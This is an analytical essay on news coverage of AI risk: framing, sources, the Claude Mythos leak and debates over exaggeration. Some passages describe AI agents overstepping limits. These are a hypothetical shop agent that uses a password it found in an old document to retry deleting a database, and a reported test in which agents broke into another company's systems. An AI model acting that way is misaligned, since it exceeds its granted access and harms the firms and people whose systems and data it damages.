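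The search method may partly explain the fall. The filter matched the term "AI", so it would apparently have skipped sentences in which ChatGPT was the thinker or speaker, which is where such wording is most likely to appear after November 2022. A separate comparison supports this explanation. The most common roles for "AI" were as a technical object, such as a device or something people use. Only three of ChatGPT's ten most common roles were also among the top ten for "AI", and most of the others involved communication, such as receiving a request or giving a reply. When journalists quoted a chatbot's output, they almost always wrote that the chatbot had "said" or "claimed" it.

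The two counts together suggest that the press mostly describes AI in general as a technology that people use, but more often describes chatbots as things that act. Much of this difference comes from how chatbots are designed, because journalists can easily quote a program that answers questions and calls itself "I".

Professional outlets may describe AI more consistently than ordinary users do. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health. Humanlike descriptions varied more on TikTok and Reddit than in the professional material. All the channels seldom explained that a language model generates new text rather than looking answers up. Readers would need to know this to judge whether it is fair to write that a model "says" something.

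### From tool to digital mind

People who work with AI also disagree about what it is. Some see it as a passive tool and others as a coworker or "digital mind", a debate that Anthis and colleagues describe as one over "mind". They used topic models, which find groups of related words, to analyze newspaper articles and 1,391,195 tweets from verified Twitter accounts. Their software represented each word as a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appeared in similar surroundings. An algorithm then found a set of building blocks for these lists, and the researchers named each block after the words nearest to it.

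One block from the newspapers, labelled "Humanlikeness", had "lifelike", "avatar" and "boyfriend" among its nearest words. Another, "Smart Home", was close to "voice-controlled" and "smart speakers". Newspapers evidently write about AI both as a companion and as a household appliance. The method can't show which frame a given sentence uses, because it tracks which words occur together and largely ignores who does what to whom. It would treat "AI replaced the clerk" and "the firm replaced the clerk with AI" almost identically.

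The interviews show how people argue about whether AI is a tool or something that acts. The team interviewed 44 AI professionals, including managers, data scientists and salespeople, whom they found through the attendance lists of LinkedIn events. They held 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and spoke to 13 of the people in both years.

Sergio, one of the interviewees, thought that talk of AI coworkers was mainly "a marketing ploy" and that AI was "still a tool". Raymond would not call a chatbot an entity but suggested "early proto-entity". Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, expected AI to become very capable, but he thought it was a mistake for people to imagine themselves in its place because it probably had no single overarching goal.

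Published classifications of AI roles often use two scales: how much the machine does by itself, and how closely a person is involved. In one that Anthis and colleagues cite, both an "assistant" and a "mediator" act with high autonomy, but people are much more involved with a mediator. The interviews and texts mostly combined the two into a single scale from tool to coworker. On that scale, an AI that does more by itself appears to be under less human control. But software can carry out a hundred steps while an engineer watches each one and is able to stop it, so a headline like "AI agent wipes database" need not mean that nobody could have intervened.

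The interviewees build, sell or manage AI, so the interviews can't show how newspaper readers think. The paper describes the range of views and the arguments people use for them, but doesn't give a percentage for each position.

### The case against agent wording

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, as summarised by Anthis and colleagues, think that debates about AI risk confuse two kinds of autonomy. A machine may run without supervision, but the autonomy that leads to harm belongs to the people who choose to build and deploy it. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore propose that "AI system" should cover the people involved as well as the program. In the furniture shop, the system would include the manager who granted the access and the company that sold the software.

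Bender and Inie similarly complain that the press has largely let AI companies set the terms of the debate, including the vocabulary. They argue that when journalists write that a chatbot "lies", readers credit it with an intention and lose sight of the people who are accountable for the text. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had already warned researchers in 1976 not to name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND", because they would fool others and most of all themselves. He suggested calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether anybody could show that it understood something.

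A Brookings commentary applies the argument to law. If a rule covers cases where "AI makes a decision", the phrase doesn't distinguish a program's output from an official's choice to act on it, and only the official can answer to a court. The commentary recommends keeping "decide" for people and institutions. It would replace a sentence such as "AI verifies identity" with a longer one that names the contractor that runs the face-matching software, the firm that developed it and the threshold for a match.

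Paul, one of the interviewees, had sat on a large international organisation's AI ethics committee, which broke up without adopting any standard. He said the other members were frustrated that they could not make the AI itself a moral agent, while he thought whoever gave the order was responsible. This is one man's account of a committee he disliked, but it illustrates the dangerous confusion that Johnson and Verdicchio describe.

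Writers who make people, rather than AI, the subject of a sentence still have to decide which people to name. Another interviewee, Simon, described modern AI as "bits on bits on bits", assembled by so many people that no one understands the whole or is accountable for it. Some who object to describing AI as something that acts also object to the word "tool". Glessmer now prefers "AI products", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

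### The case for it

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes functional agency, which concerns what a system does, from stronger kinds that involve intention or responsibility. This distinction can be used to defend some descriptions of AI as an agent. Engineers used "agent" in the functional sense long before marketers used the word. Brookings concedes that in early AI research it meant a system that selects actions in an environment to score well on some measure.

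The word "tool" fits a hammer or a calculator, because a person chooses each use and can predict the result. It fits less well when software chooses the steps. In the furniture shop example, the worker might type one sentence. The agent might then list the databases, try to delete a group of files, get an error message, find an administrator's password in an old document, and use it to try again. People chose the goal and left the password in the document, but nobody chose that sequence. "Worker wipes database with AI tool" leaves out that the agent chose its own steps, which is what other firms with the same software most need to know.

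Brookings recommends verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for statutes. These suit a program that turns one input into one output, but a journalist needs verbs of action to report that software met an obstacle and went round it.

Reporters can describe what an AI system did without saying that it wanted anything, and separating the two reduces much of the disagreement. Readers of "An AI agent with unrestricted access to the firm's servers deleted its customer database" learn what the software did and get a hint of who allowed it. Adding "using a password it had found" gives them the troubling detail without implying desire. Verbs such as "tried" and "planned" are harder to judge. Bender and Inie would probably reject them for suggesting thought, but an engineer might reply that "planned" is the shortest accurate description of a program that writes out a list of steps and then follows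 it.

The disagreement is also about whether people can control AI. Brookings says humanlike wording feeds misconceptions, including the idea that AI systems are beyond human control. The journalist Zach Seward, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly objects that such wording suggests people are "even subservient to" AI and can do nothing about it. Agent wording is misleading if people can always correct and stop these systems, but if they sometimes cannot, the misleading word is "tool". Whether they can depends on how the systems behave and how people supervise them, not on how the press describes them. Even a program with no wishes could cause a loss of control.

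Raymond raised an unusual objection to the ideal of AI as a tool. A perfect tool obeys whoever holds it, including someone who wants to do enormous damage, so he would prefer an AI that could refuse. His worry is about misuse, but it is also a reason to doubt that an AI is safer the more it resembles a tool.

### The Terminator problem

Fiction gave readers pictures of rebellious machines long before there were chatbots to report on. Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", and Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe", about a computer that becomes sentient. Bender argues that this literature matters because it shapes how the public imagines AI. The best-known example now is probably James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network turns on humanity, starts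 a nuclear war and sends a killing machine in human form back in time.

The film is useful to journalists because loss of control is abstract and hard to illustrate. When an article mentions the Terminator, readers immediately understand what kind of fear it is about and can picture it. But the film also combines a fairly modest claim, that people might one day be unable to shut down an AI, with time travel, a metal skeleton and a grudge against the human race. A reader who rightly finds those details absurd may reject the claim too. She may also conclude that AI will be harmless as long as it has no body and no hatred, though the agent in the furniture shop had neither.

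There is little direct evidence for this double effect. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the idea of AI as humanlike science-fiction technology is perhaps one of the most common frames, which they attribute to decades of films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. Their topic models offer some support. In the newspaper articles, the words nearest to the block they named "Dystopia" include "dystopian future", "sci-fi" and "science fiction", which suggests that newspapers use science-fiction vocabulary to describe dark futures with AI. "Terminator" and "RoboCop" appear in a block of film words from Twitter. These results don't show how many news articles mention *The Terminator* or how readers understood those mentions.

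A person can both see AI as a tool and be impatient with dramatic warnings about it. Sergio, the interviewee who still saw AI as a tool, said that when he hears "catastrophic" or other "big sounding words" about AI, he switches off completely and can't take things seriously. He is one of 44 professionals, and he was talking about alarming language in general and didn't mention films.

Vague warnings about AI have become more common in the press. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports that, among hand-coded sentences about danger, the share in which AI posed a very broad or unspecified threat rose after ChatGPT's release from 13 to 28 percent by one coder's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. Warnings that mention only "the dangers of AI" leave readers the most room to imagine the danger themselves, and some will surely picture one from films.

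Fiction also depicts obedient machines. Charles, another interviewee, loved the scenes in *Star Trek* where Captain Kirk taps his collar and asks the computer a question, because he saw Kirk as the master of the technology. He contrasted them with the film *WALL-E*, in which he thought people had become slaves to technology. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the most famous scheme for keeping robots obedient, also come from a story, "Runaround" (1942). In it, the laws conflict, and the robot runs in circles while the two men who depend on it work out how to make it stop.

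## Who supplies the press with its account of AI risk?

Journalists choose their own words and pictures, but few can examine an AI system themselves, so they depend on others to tell them what it can do and how it might go wrong. These sources include company spokespeople, academics, campaigners, politicians and former employees, many of whom gain or lose depending on the coverage.

### How a leak became a story

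In March 2026 *Fortune* reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, was testing an unannounced model, Claude Mythos. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) gives enough detail to trace the story from its source to publication.

The story began with an unpublished blog post in which Anthropic had already chosen to emphasise the danger to cybersecurity. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that hackers using such systems would soon outpace defenders.

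Anthropic published the draft by accident. Its publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, and the company blamed human error. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the material. *Fortune* asked Pauwels to assess it, and he counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were unused banners and logos, and the title of one mentioned an employee's parental leave. *Fortune* led its story with the new model and put a planned retreat for European chief executives much further down.

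*Fortune* then contacted Anthropic, which closed the store to the public and supplied a statement. A spokesperson called the model "a step change" and the most capable the company had built. *Fortune*'s headline used "step change" and didn't mention danger, but the article described the cybersecurity risks.

Other outlets emphasized different parts of the same draft. Quartz stressed danger, putting "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" in the summary under its headline. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) stressed progress, with a headline about the model's test scores. Only Anthropic and some early customers had the model, so reporters could not check the claims about risks or scores by trying it.

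Who makes the first decisions about a story on AI risk depends on how the story starts. The organisers of an open letter choose its wording and publication date and invite the signatories. An employee who resigns decides whether to explain why, unless a contract forbids it. In a lawsuit, lawyers decide which documents to file, and a judge may keep some of them secret. With a research paper, the university's or company's press office often writes the summary that reporters see first. An editor then decides whether any of this is news, and usually asks the company concerned for comment.

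### Industry as the main source

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) is mainly about industry's influence on AI coverage, though it also reports political differences. The researchers analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims and treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter.

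According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), a press release about the study, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied a third of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as governments.

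The press release gives the one-third figure as a share of articles. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a later factsheet from the Reuters Institute, which also published the study, gives it as a share of unique sources, alongside 17 percent for academics. The factsheet's version is probably correct, since it fits the comparison with universities. If a third of sources came from industry, the share of articles that quoted industry could have been much higher, because an article can quote several people.

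Warnings about AI, like promises about it, often came from people who ran technology companies. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned the technology entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had already warned several times that AI could threaten humanity.

Many of the academics journalists turn to for a more independent view also work with companies. For its later factsheet, the Reuters Institute searched major news outlets for mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited university AI researchers in each of Britain and the United States. Researchers with an industry affiliation made up 16 percent of the group but received 64.8 percent of the news mentions. They received only 18.3 percent of the academic citations, so their prominence in research doesn't explain the gap.

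Twelve scholars, two of them philosophers, accounted for 64.1 percent of the mentions, and nine of the twelve had strong industry ties. More than half of the researchers in each country did not appear in the news.

These figures don't prove that company jobs make academics famous. Technology companies have large publicity departments, but they also recruit academics who are already well known, sometimes by letting them keep a university post. One British journalist complained to the researchers that every academic in the field "ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. The study also doesn't show that academics with company ties speak more favourably about AI.

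*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found an even larger industry share in *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in commercial technology. Of the people mentioned, 3.5 percent came from civil society organisations. When the newspaper discussed what a product could do, it tended to call people inside the industry "experts". It called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert", and it usually presented outside experts as sceptics.

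Both studies found that industry supplied more sources than any other group, and that few sources spoke for the public. Their figures for industry's share, 33 percent in 2018 and 67 percent in 2024, don't show that it doubled, because the studies cover different countries and count different things. Barakat also gives no sample size, and her research firm campaigns for a wider range of voices in AI coverage.

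### How sources and tone go together

Vicsek and colleagues tested whether articles that relied on different sources also presented different views of AI. They collected 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the *Wall Street Journal* (100), the *New York Times* (60) and the *Washington Post* (48) whose title or first paragraph was about AI. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, and agreement between them was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha.

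The coverage was fairly cautious. Most articles used neither grand promises nor the language of disappointment, though disappointment was more common. Grand promises usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry. Even so, benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of articles, while the reverse was true in 37 percent.

The drawback these newspapers mentioned most often that year was that AI did not work very well, which came up in 53 percent of articles. Nine percent mentioned unforeseen or runaway risks, five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

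The researchers then sorted the articles by whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Anyone developing or selling the product, including university researchers, counted as having a stake.

| People cited | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
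| Only other people, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

This is a very large difference, but it doesn't show that the sources caused the tone. A reporter writing about a clever new product will call the company that makes it, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will look for other people. The *Wall Street Journal*, a business newspaper, also supplied nearly half the sample and was the most favourable of the three.

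When an article cited only invested people, any criticism had to come from the reporter. Costs still dominated in 21 percent of these articles (about 11), and in those the reporters gave their own negative opinions. The share of articles citing only invested people that emphasised costs was 38 percent at the *New York Times* and 7 percent at the *Wall Street Journal*.

Politicians and officials were more critical of AI than companies were. Of the articles that cited politicians or officials, 63 percent were mainly about AI's drawbacks, as were 56 percent of those that cited former employees of companies. People from companies appeared in 155 articles and activists in eight, seven of which were mainly about drawbacks.

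All of this coverage came before ChatGPT. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026), published in *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, examines coverage of generative AI in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It analyses which sources the newspapers quoted, which effects of the technology they described, and where they placed responsibility for causing and solving ethical problems. Social and economic effects came up most often. The newspapers placed responsibility at the level of society more often than on individuals.

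In research on news, society-level responsibility usually means the responsibility of governments, companies and other institutions. Attributing responsibility at this level suits readers who expect institutions to keep AI under control, because it points to bodies that could act. But it can also leave no one in particular responsible. "Society must decide how to use chatbots," for example, doesn't name a company that should test its product or an official who should inspect it.

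### Are warnings a form of marketing?

Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that restricting Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to selected organisations while warning about it was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million.

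The argument depends on the fact that a dangerous model must also be powerful. A company that says its model could break into well-defended networks is also saying that the model is extremely good with code. Reporters would treat a claim about coding ability alone as advertising, but they treat the warning as news. Limiting access makes the product scarce and presents the company as a responsible guardian. Altman added that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group.

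The leaked draft gives this argument some support, since "far ahead of any other AI model" would work equally well as a warning or as advertising. The same files included plans for the executives' retreat, where guests would try unreleased Claude features. Nolan describes the event as part of Anthropic's effort to win large corporate customers. But the draft can't show whether Anthropic believed its own warning, because Anthropic's staff wrote it for the public and it would have read much the same either way. An internal memo contradicting the draft would have revealed far more about what the company believed.

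Altman was not neutral either, because he was promoting OpenAI's policy of broader releases. By his reasoning, OpenAI's own similar warning was also an advertisement. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex and classified it as "high capability" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label.

The warnings don't come mainly from people with something to sell, which suggests they are not only marketing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* notes that governments and organisations around the world raised alarms about the model. This is weak evidence, because they did so after Anthropic's announcement and may have just believed it. Warnings from academics with no AI company to promote are stronger evidence, and some of these academics signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives.

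Some critics also warn about AI in ways that would hurt sales. In the *Washington Post* in 2022, Margaret Mitchell and the researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired as co-lead of its ethical AI team, urged scientists to "cool the fever-pitch hype" and the press to stop falling for seemingly magical systems. The marketing argument applies only to warnings about extraordinary capability, so it can't explain warnings like these, which make the product sound less powerful.

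Some people have given up money or a job to give such warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. People who resign may gain an audience or a new career, but Kokotajlo's refusal is hard to explain as an attempt to promote OpenAI.

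A delayed release is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave up some immediate sales by limiting Mythos to selected organisations, and a company that did not believe its own warning would have less reason to do that. However, according to the leaked draft, the model was also expensive to run and not ready for general release, so Anthropic might have started with a small group of customers anyway. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 because of possible misuse, and released it that November. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it lost no sales, and the delay brought it a great deal of press attention. A company would show more convincingly that it believed its warning if it held back a finished, affordable model for a long time while its rivals sold theirs.

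The marketing argument probably explains some of the wording and timing of company warnings, but not why so many other people share the concern. It also can't show whether a warning is true, since Anthropic could have profited from its statements about Mythos, believed them and been right. Polls on whether executives mean their warnings can't show whether the warnings are true either. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is about a warning's effect, whatever its motive. A reporter would learn more by asking who outside the company has tested the model.

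### Pressures on the newsroom

Companies have an advantage partly because journalists are short of time. In the Reuters Institute research, one British technology reporter said they probably received at least one email a day mentioning AI. Some reporters regularly wrote articles from press releases, while others strongly denied doing so. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets to meet, so they returned to subjects and people that had attracted readers before. A few reused quotations from other articles, which one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". These habits help explain why a dozen academics received most of the attention.

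Brennen linked the industry-led coverage of 2018 to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Málaga, also points to a lack of AI training in newsrooms and a lack of editors who can judge the field critically. It scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers on an "AI anxiety" index, which combined features such as AI as the grammatical subject, words about an uncertain future and clickbait. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, the average score rose by 61 percent at regional newspapers and fell by 7 percent at national ones. This may be because regional newspapers seldom have an AI specialist, but the study did not measure reporters' expertise. The index is also rather rough, since its components were only weakly consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.587).

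Much of the caution in American reporting may have little to do with AI or with the people quoted. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, using two language models to infer the moral of each article. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation. The study then looked at 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI.

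North American outlets were more negative than outlets in other regions, both about AI and about other subjects. Their AI articles had an estimated 33.1 percent chance of being negative, lower than the 40.8 percent for their comparison articles. In the other regions, the figures were about 13 to 15 percent for AI and 15 to 25 percent for the comparison articles. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's sentiment, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points.

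That adjustment probably removes too much. An article about a dangerous AI system is negative because the system is dangerous, so adjusting for negativity also removes some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison articles are better evidence, although they also came from a search for "AI" and many probably mentioned it only in passing. They suggest that American editors often look for the bad news in a company's cheerful announcement, whatever the announcement is about.

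Reporters who cover AI laboratories also need access to them. A company decides who may interview its researchers and who may try its restricted models. A reporter who relies on this access has a reason not to offend the company. The Mythos story was an exception, because *Fortune* had the documents before it spoke to Anthropic. Reporting of this kind often depends on people inside a company who will talk. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a start-up that plans to use AI to evaluate journalism, which press freedom advocates fear will discourage reporting based on whistleblowers.

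Charities pay for some of the specialist reporting that newsrooms have cut. The non-profit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work on AI at established outlets. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI. This money could draw reporters towards the dangers that donors care about most, even if nobody interferes in an article, by increasing the number of journalists who know those dangers well. But a reporter with a year to learn about AI may depend less on press releases.

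Publishers have financial interests of their own. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI systems. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal in May 2024 that lets OpenAI use its journalism. These interests might make coverage harsher in the *Times* and friendlier in the *Journal*.

The *Wall Street Journal* was already friendlier to AI than the *New York Times* in 2021 and 2022, before either the lawsuit or the deal. In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues studied, benefits dominated in 58 percent of the *Journal*'s articles and 38 percent of the *Times*'s. The *Washington Post* was the most critical of the three, although its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which sells AI services. Barakat made her count in the three months after the lawsuit, and the *New York Times* was still relying on industry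 voices then. To find out whether deals and lawsuits affect coverage, researchers would have to compare the same newspapers before and after, alongside newspapers that had neither.

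## Does the press overstate or understate the risk?

Some critics accuse the press of exaggerating the dangers of AI, and others accuse it of playing them down. The two groups often have different errors in mind, some much easier to check than others.

### What would count as an error

Factual errors are the easiest kind of misreporting to check. If a newspaper reports that a company admitted its AI "went rogue", anyone can look up the company's statement and see whether it used those words. But the full record may not appear until weeks later, so a report can match everything the public knew when it was published and still turn out to be wrong.

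An article can also be accurate but leave out how likely a danger is or when it might arrive. The headline "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn" is accurate whether the experts mean a 1 percent chance this century or a 50 percent chance by 2035. Readers can quickly check whether an article gives a figure, but nobody can yet check whether the figure is right.

Journalists may misrepresent expert opinion, for example by presenting a common view as eccentric. Researchers can check for this by comparing press coverage with surveys of experts, if enough experts answered them.

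The hardest complaint to settle is that the press gives a danger too much or too little attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, note that analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. This is very difficult when nobody agrees on the probability. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives at a probability of 1 percent, but 8,000 at one in a million. In the 27-country count, existential risk appeared in 2.8 percent of AI articles. That will seem far too little to someone who puts the probability at 1 percent, and may seem too much to someone who puts it at one in a million.

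Editors give space to what is new rather than to what is expected to kill the most people, which is why one plane crash gets more coverage than a month of road accidents.

### The charge of exaggeration

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that the public gets "the science-fiction version of the AI story", in which AI either saves everyone or kills everyone. It says journalists cover the possibilities in between but debate them less because they are less "sexy". The article quotes Nick Diakopoulos, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, who calls this a "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. Diakopoulos also worked on the 27-country count, which found far more articles about jobs, deception and privacy than about extinction. The complaint and the count could both be right, since journalists may seldom write about extinction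 but make it sound like a film when they do.

Other critics object to the emphasis on extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) responded to the one-sentence statement on extinction the day it came out. They argued that any harm a rogue AI might do is likely to come much sooner from a "rogue human" with an AI's help. They also suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They therefore wanted less "alarming the public with ambiguous projections" and more work on harms that AI was already causing. They said extreme risks could be part of the conversation but should not dominate it.

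Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also argue, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, that attention is limited. Governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems, so focusing on extinction takes time away from surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. They compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, which makes every other problem look trivial. Both essays were aimed at the people who signed the statement, but most of the public heard of it through the press, so the argument applies to editors too.

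Bareis and colleagues think warnings of extinction have the characteristics of hype, because they raise the stakes as high as possible and so attract the media. They found many bold claims with little support in the papers they reviewed, and definitions of AI that relied on consciousness or sentience. But they included only peer-reviewed work found in a September 2024 search, so the review did not cover the company reports and outside investigations that journalists now rely on for much of their reporting about AI systems.

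Journalists are also accused of repeating claims without checking them, sometimes including claims made by the AI itself. Freezenet's *Mainstream Media Publishes More Misleading Headlines About AI* collects reports that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had "apologized" for generating a sexualised image of children. The *Guardian*, *Newsweek*, CNBC and Reuters were among the outlets that reported this. But Grok had also produced a message telling people who objected to "maybe log off". A chatbot will write an apology or a dismissal depending on what a user asks for, and neither is a statement by the company. CNBC also reported Grok's claim that it was "urgently fixing" the problem, which is a job for xAI's engineers. The coverage made software seem remorseful, an error reporters could have caught by contacting xAI.

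The best reply to the charge of exaggeration is that existential risk does not dominate the news. It ranks well behind jobs and fraud in the counts, so the press already does roughly what Lazar and colleagues asked for. The space for AI news also isn't fixed, contrary to the assumption behind the argument about limited attention. Coverage rose tenfold after ChatGPT's release, so an article about extinction need not have replaced one about bias. Such articles might still make readers care less about bias, which researchers can test by experiment. Reporters can't reasonably ignore a danger that many AI researchers take seriously just because it resembles the plot of a film.

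### The charge of understatement

People who take extinction seriously complain that journalists treat it as a fringe belief, a sales pitch or a quarrel between billionaires. In *Time* in April 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the reaction to warnings about AI with the film *Don't Look Up*. In the film, two astronomers announce on television that a comet will destroy the Earth, and the presenters joke with them.

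Complaints of this kind returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and some people dismissed the disclosure as publicity. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), replied that such cynical readings distract people from thinking seriously about the risks. He quoted Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as saying that some people "become staggeringly credulous as long as the story sounds cynical and jaded enough". The technology newsletter Platformer headlined its own piece "A big week for AI denialism".

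A journalist can play down a risk without printing anything false. An article may describe where people who fear AI live and who funds them without explaining why they are afraid. An article about whether a company profits from its warnings, as in the dispute over Claude Mythos, can leave out whether the warnings are true.

A survey can test the part of the charge that calls the concern "fringe." Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If these experts are at all typical, journalists are wrong to present that concern as the view of a small group.

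But the best reply to the charge of understatement also draws on Field's survey. Being concerned about a risk is different from thinking it likely, and 43 percent of the same experts agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Journalists can't verify a forecast about 2050, but they can verify who paid for a campaign or which company gains from a regulation, and readers need to know both. The press also reported the open letter and the extinction statement all over the world. This reply is much weaker, though, when a newspaper covers only motives and never explains the argument for the risk.

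### Drama instead of hype

A study of three newspapers suggests that neither charge fully describes the coverage. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined how the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found plenty of fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also persistent tension and doubt about where AI was heading. They concluded that "hype" described the coverage poorly and proposed "mediated technological drama" instead.

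In a drama about AI, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over what it will become, and nobody knows the outcome. The word "hype" suggests a simpler process in which companies make promises, journalists repeat them, and expectations rise until the product disappoints. Journalists also take part in the drama, because they choose who gets heard and how high the stakes seem. All three newspapers, for example, compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, which presents the struggle as one over survival.

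The researchers also found that all three newspapers repeatedly presented AI as certain to transform society whatever anyone does, though whether for good or ill is still undecided. They call this idea "open-ended technological inevitability". Magalhães says the study "doesn't exactly let journalists off the hook", because presenting AI as inevitable serves the interests of big technology companies. He thinks newspapers could, and arguably should, have given more space to people who have long called for radical resistance to the way companies develop and introduce AI.

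The evidence comes from an interpretation of recurring themes in three respected newspapers. It can show what kind of story they tell but not how common that story is in the wider press, and the coverage studied ends less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Other scholars still find the term "hype" useful. The introduction to a journal special issue, *AI Hype in Journalism*, describes hype as a pervasive system built into journalism's norms and working conditions and the technology industry's language. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. These newspapers published less enthusiastic praise than critics suppose, but a good deal of hype if the word also covers the assumption that nobody can stop AI.

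An article can be critical of AI throughout and still overstate how certain AI is to spread. A reader who believes AI's spread is certain may conclude that people cannot choose whether to build powerful AI, but could still expect people to control it once it is built.

### When equal space misleads

Journalists often try to be fair by reporting both sides of a dispute. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff showed how this can bias coverage. They coded 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35 percent emphasised the human contribution but also presented the other view.

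Climate scientists were not evenly divided, and over those years they grew steadily more confident that humans were warming the planet. Suppose 95 scientists in 100 hold one view and five hold the other. A reporter who quotes one from each group gives each member of the minority as much weight as 19 members of the majority. Each quotation may be accurate and each article may seem fair, but regular readers will think scientists are evenly split.

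The lesson depends on experts mostly agreeing, and they disagree about the danger of extinction from AI. Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. He cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. Since no view of this danger has the support of 95 percent of experts, a reporter who quotes both a worried expert and a sceptical one is not giving a tiny minority half the space.

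Equal space can mislead in another way, though. A reporter who wants a lively contrast will call Yampolskiy and LeCun, and the article will then suggest that experts are either certain of doom or certain of safety. Field himself concludes that experts fall into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But his own figures suggest a large middle. If 77 percent think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent think people generally overstate those risks, at least 20 percent must think both:

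77 + 43 − 100 = 20

He identified the groups from correlations between answers, some as low as 0.25. A correlation that low makes one answer a poor predictor of another. So a respondent who believes that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself may also think that people can always switch it off.

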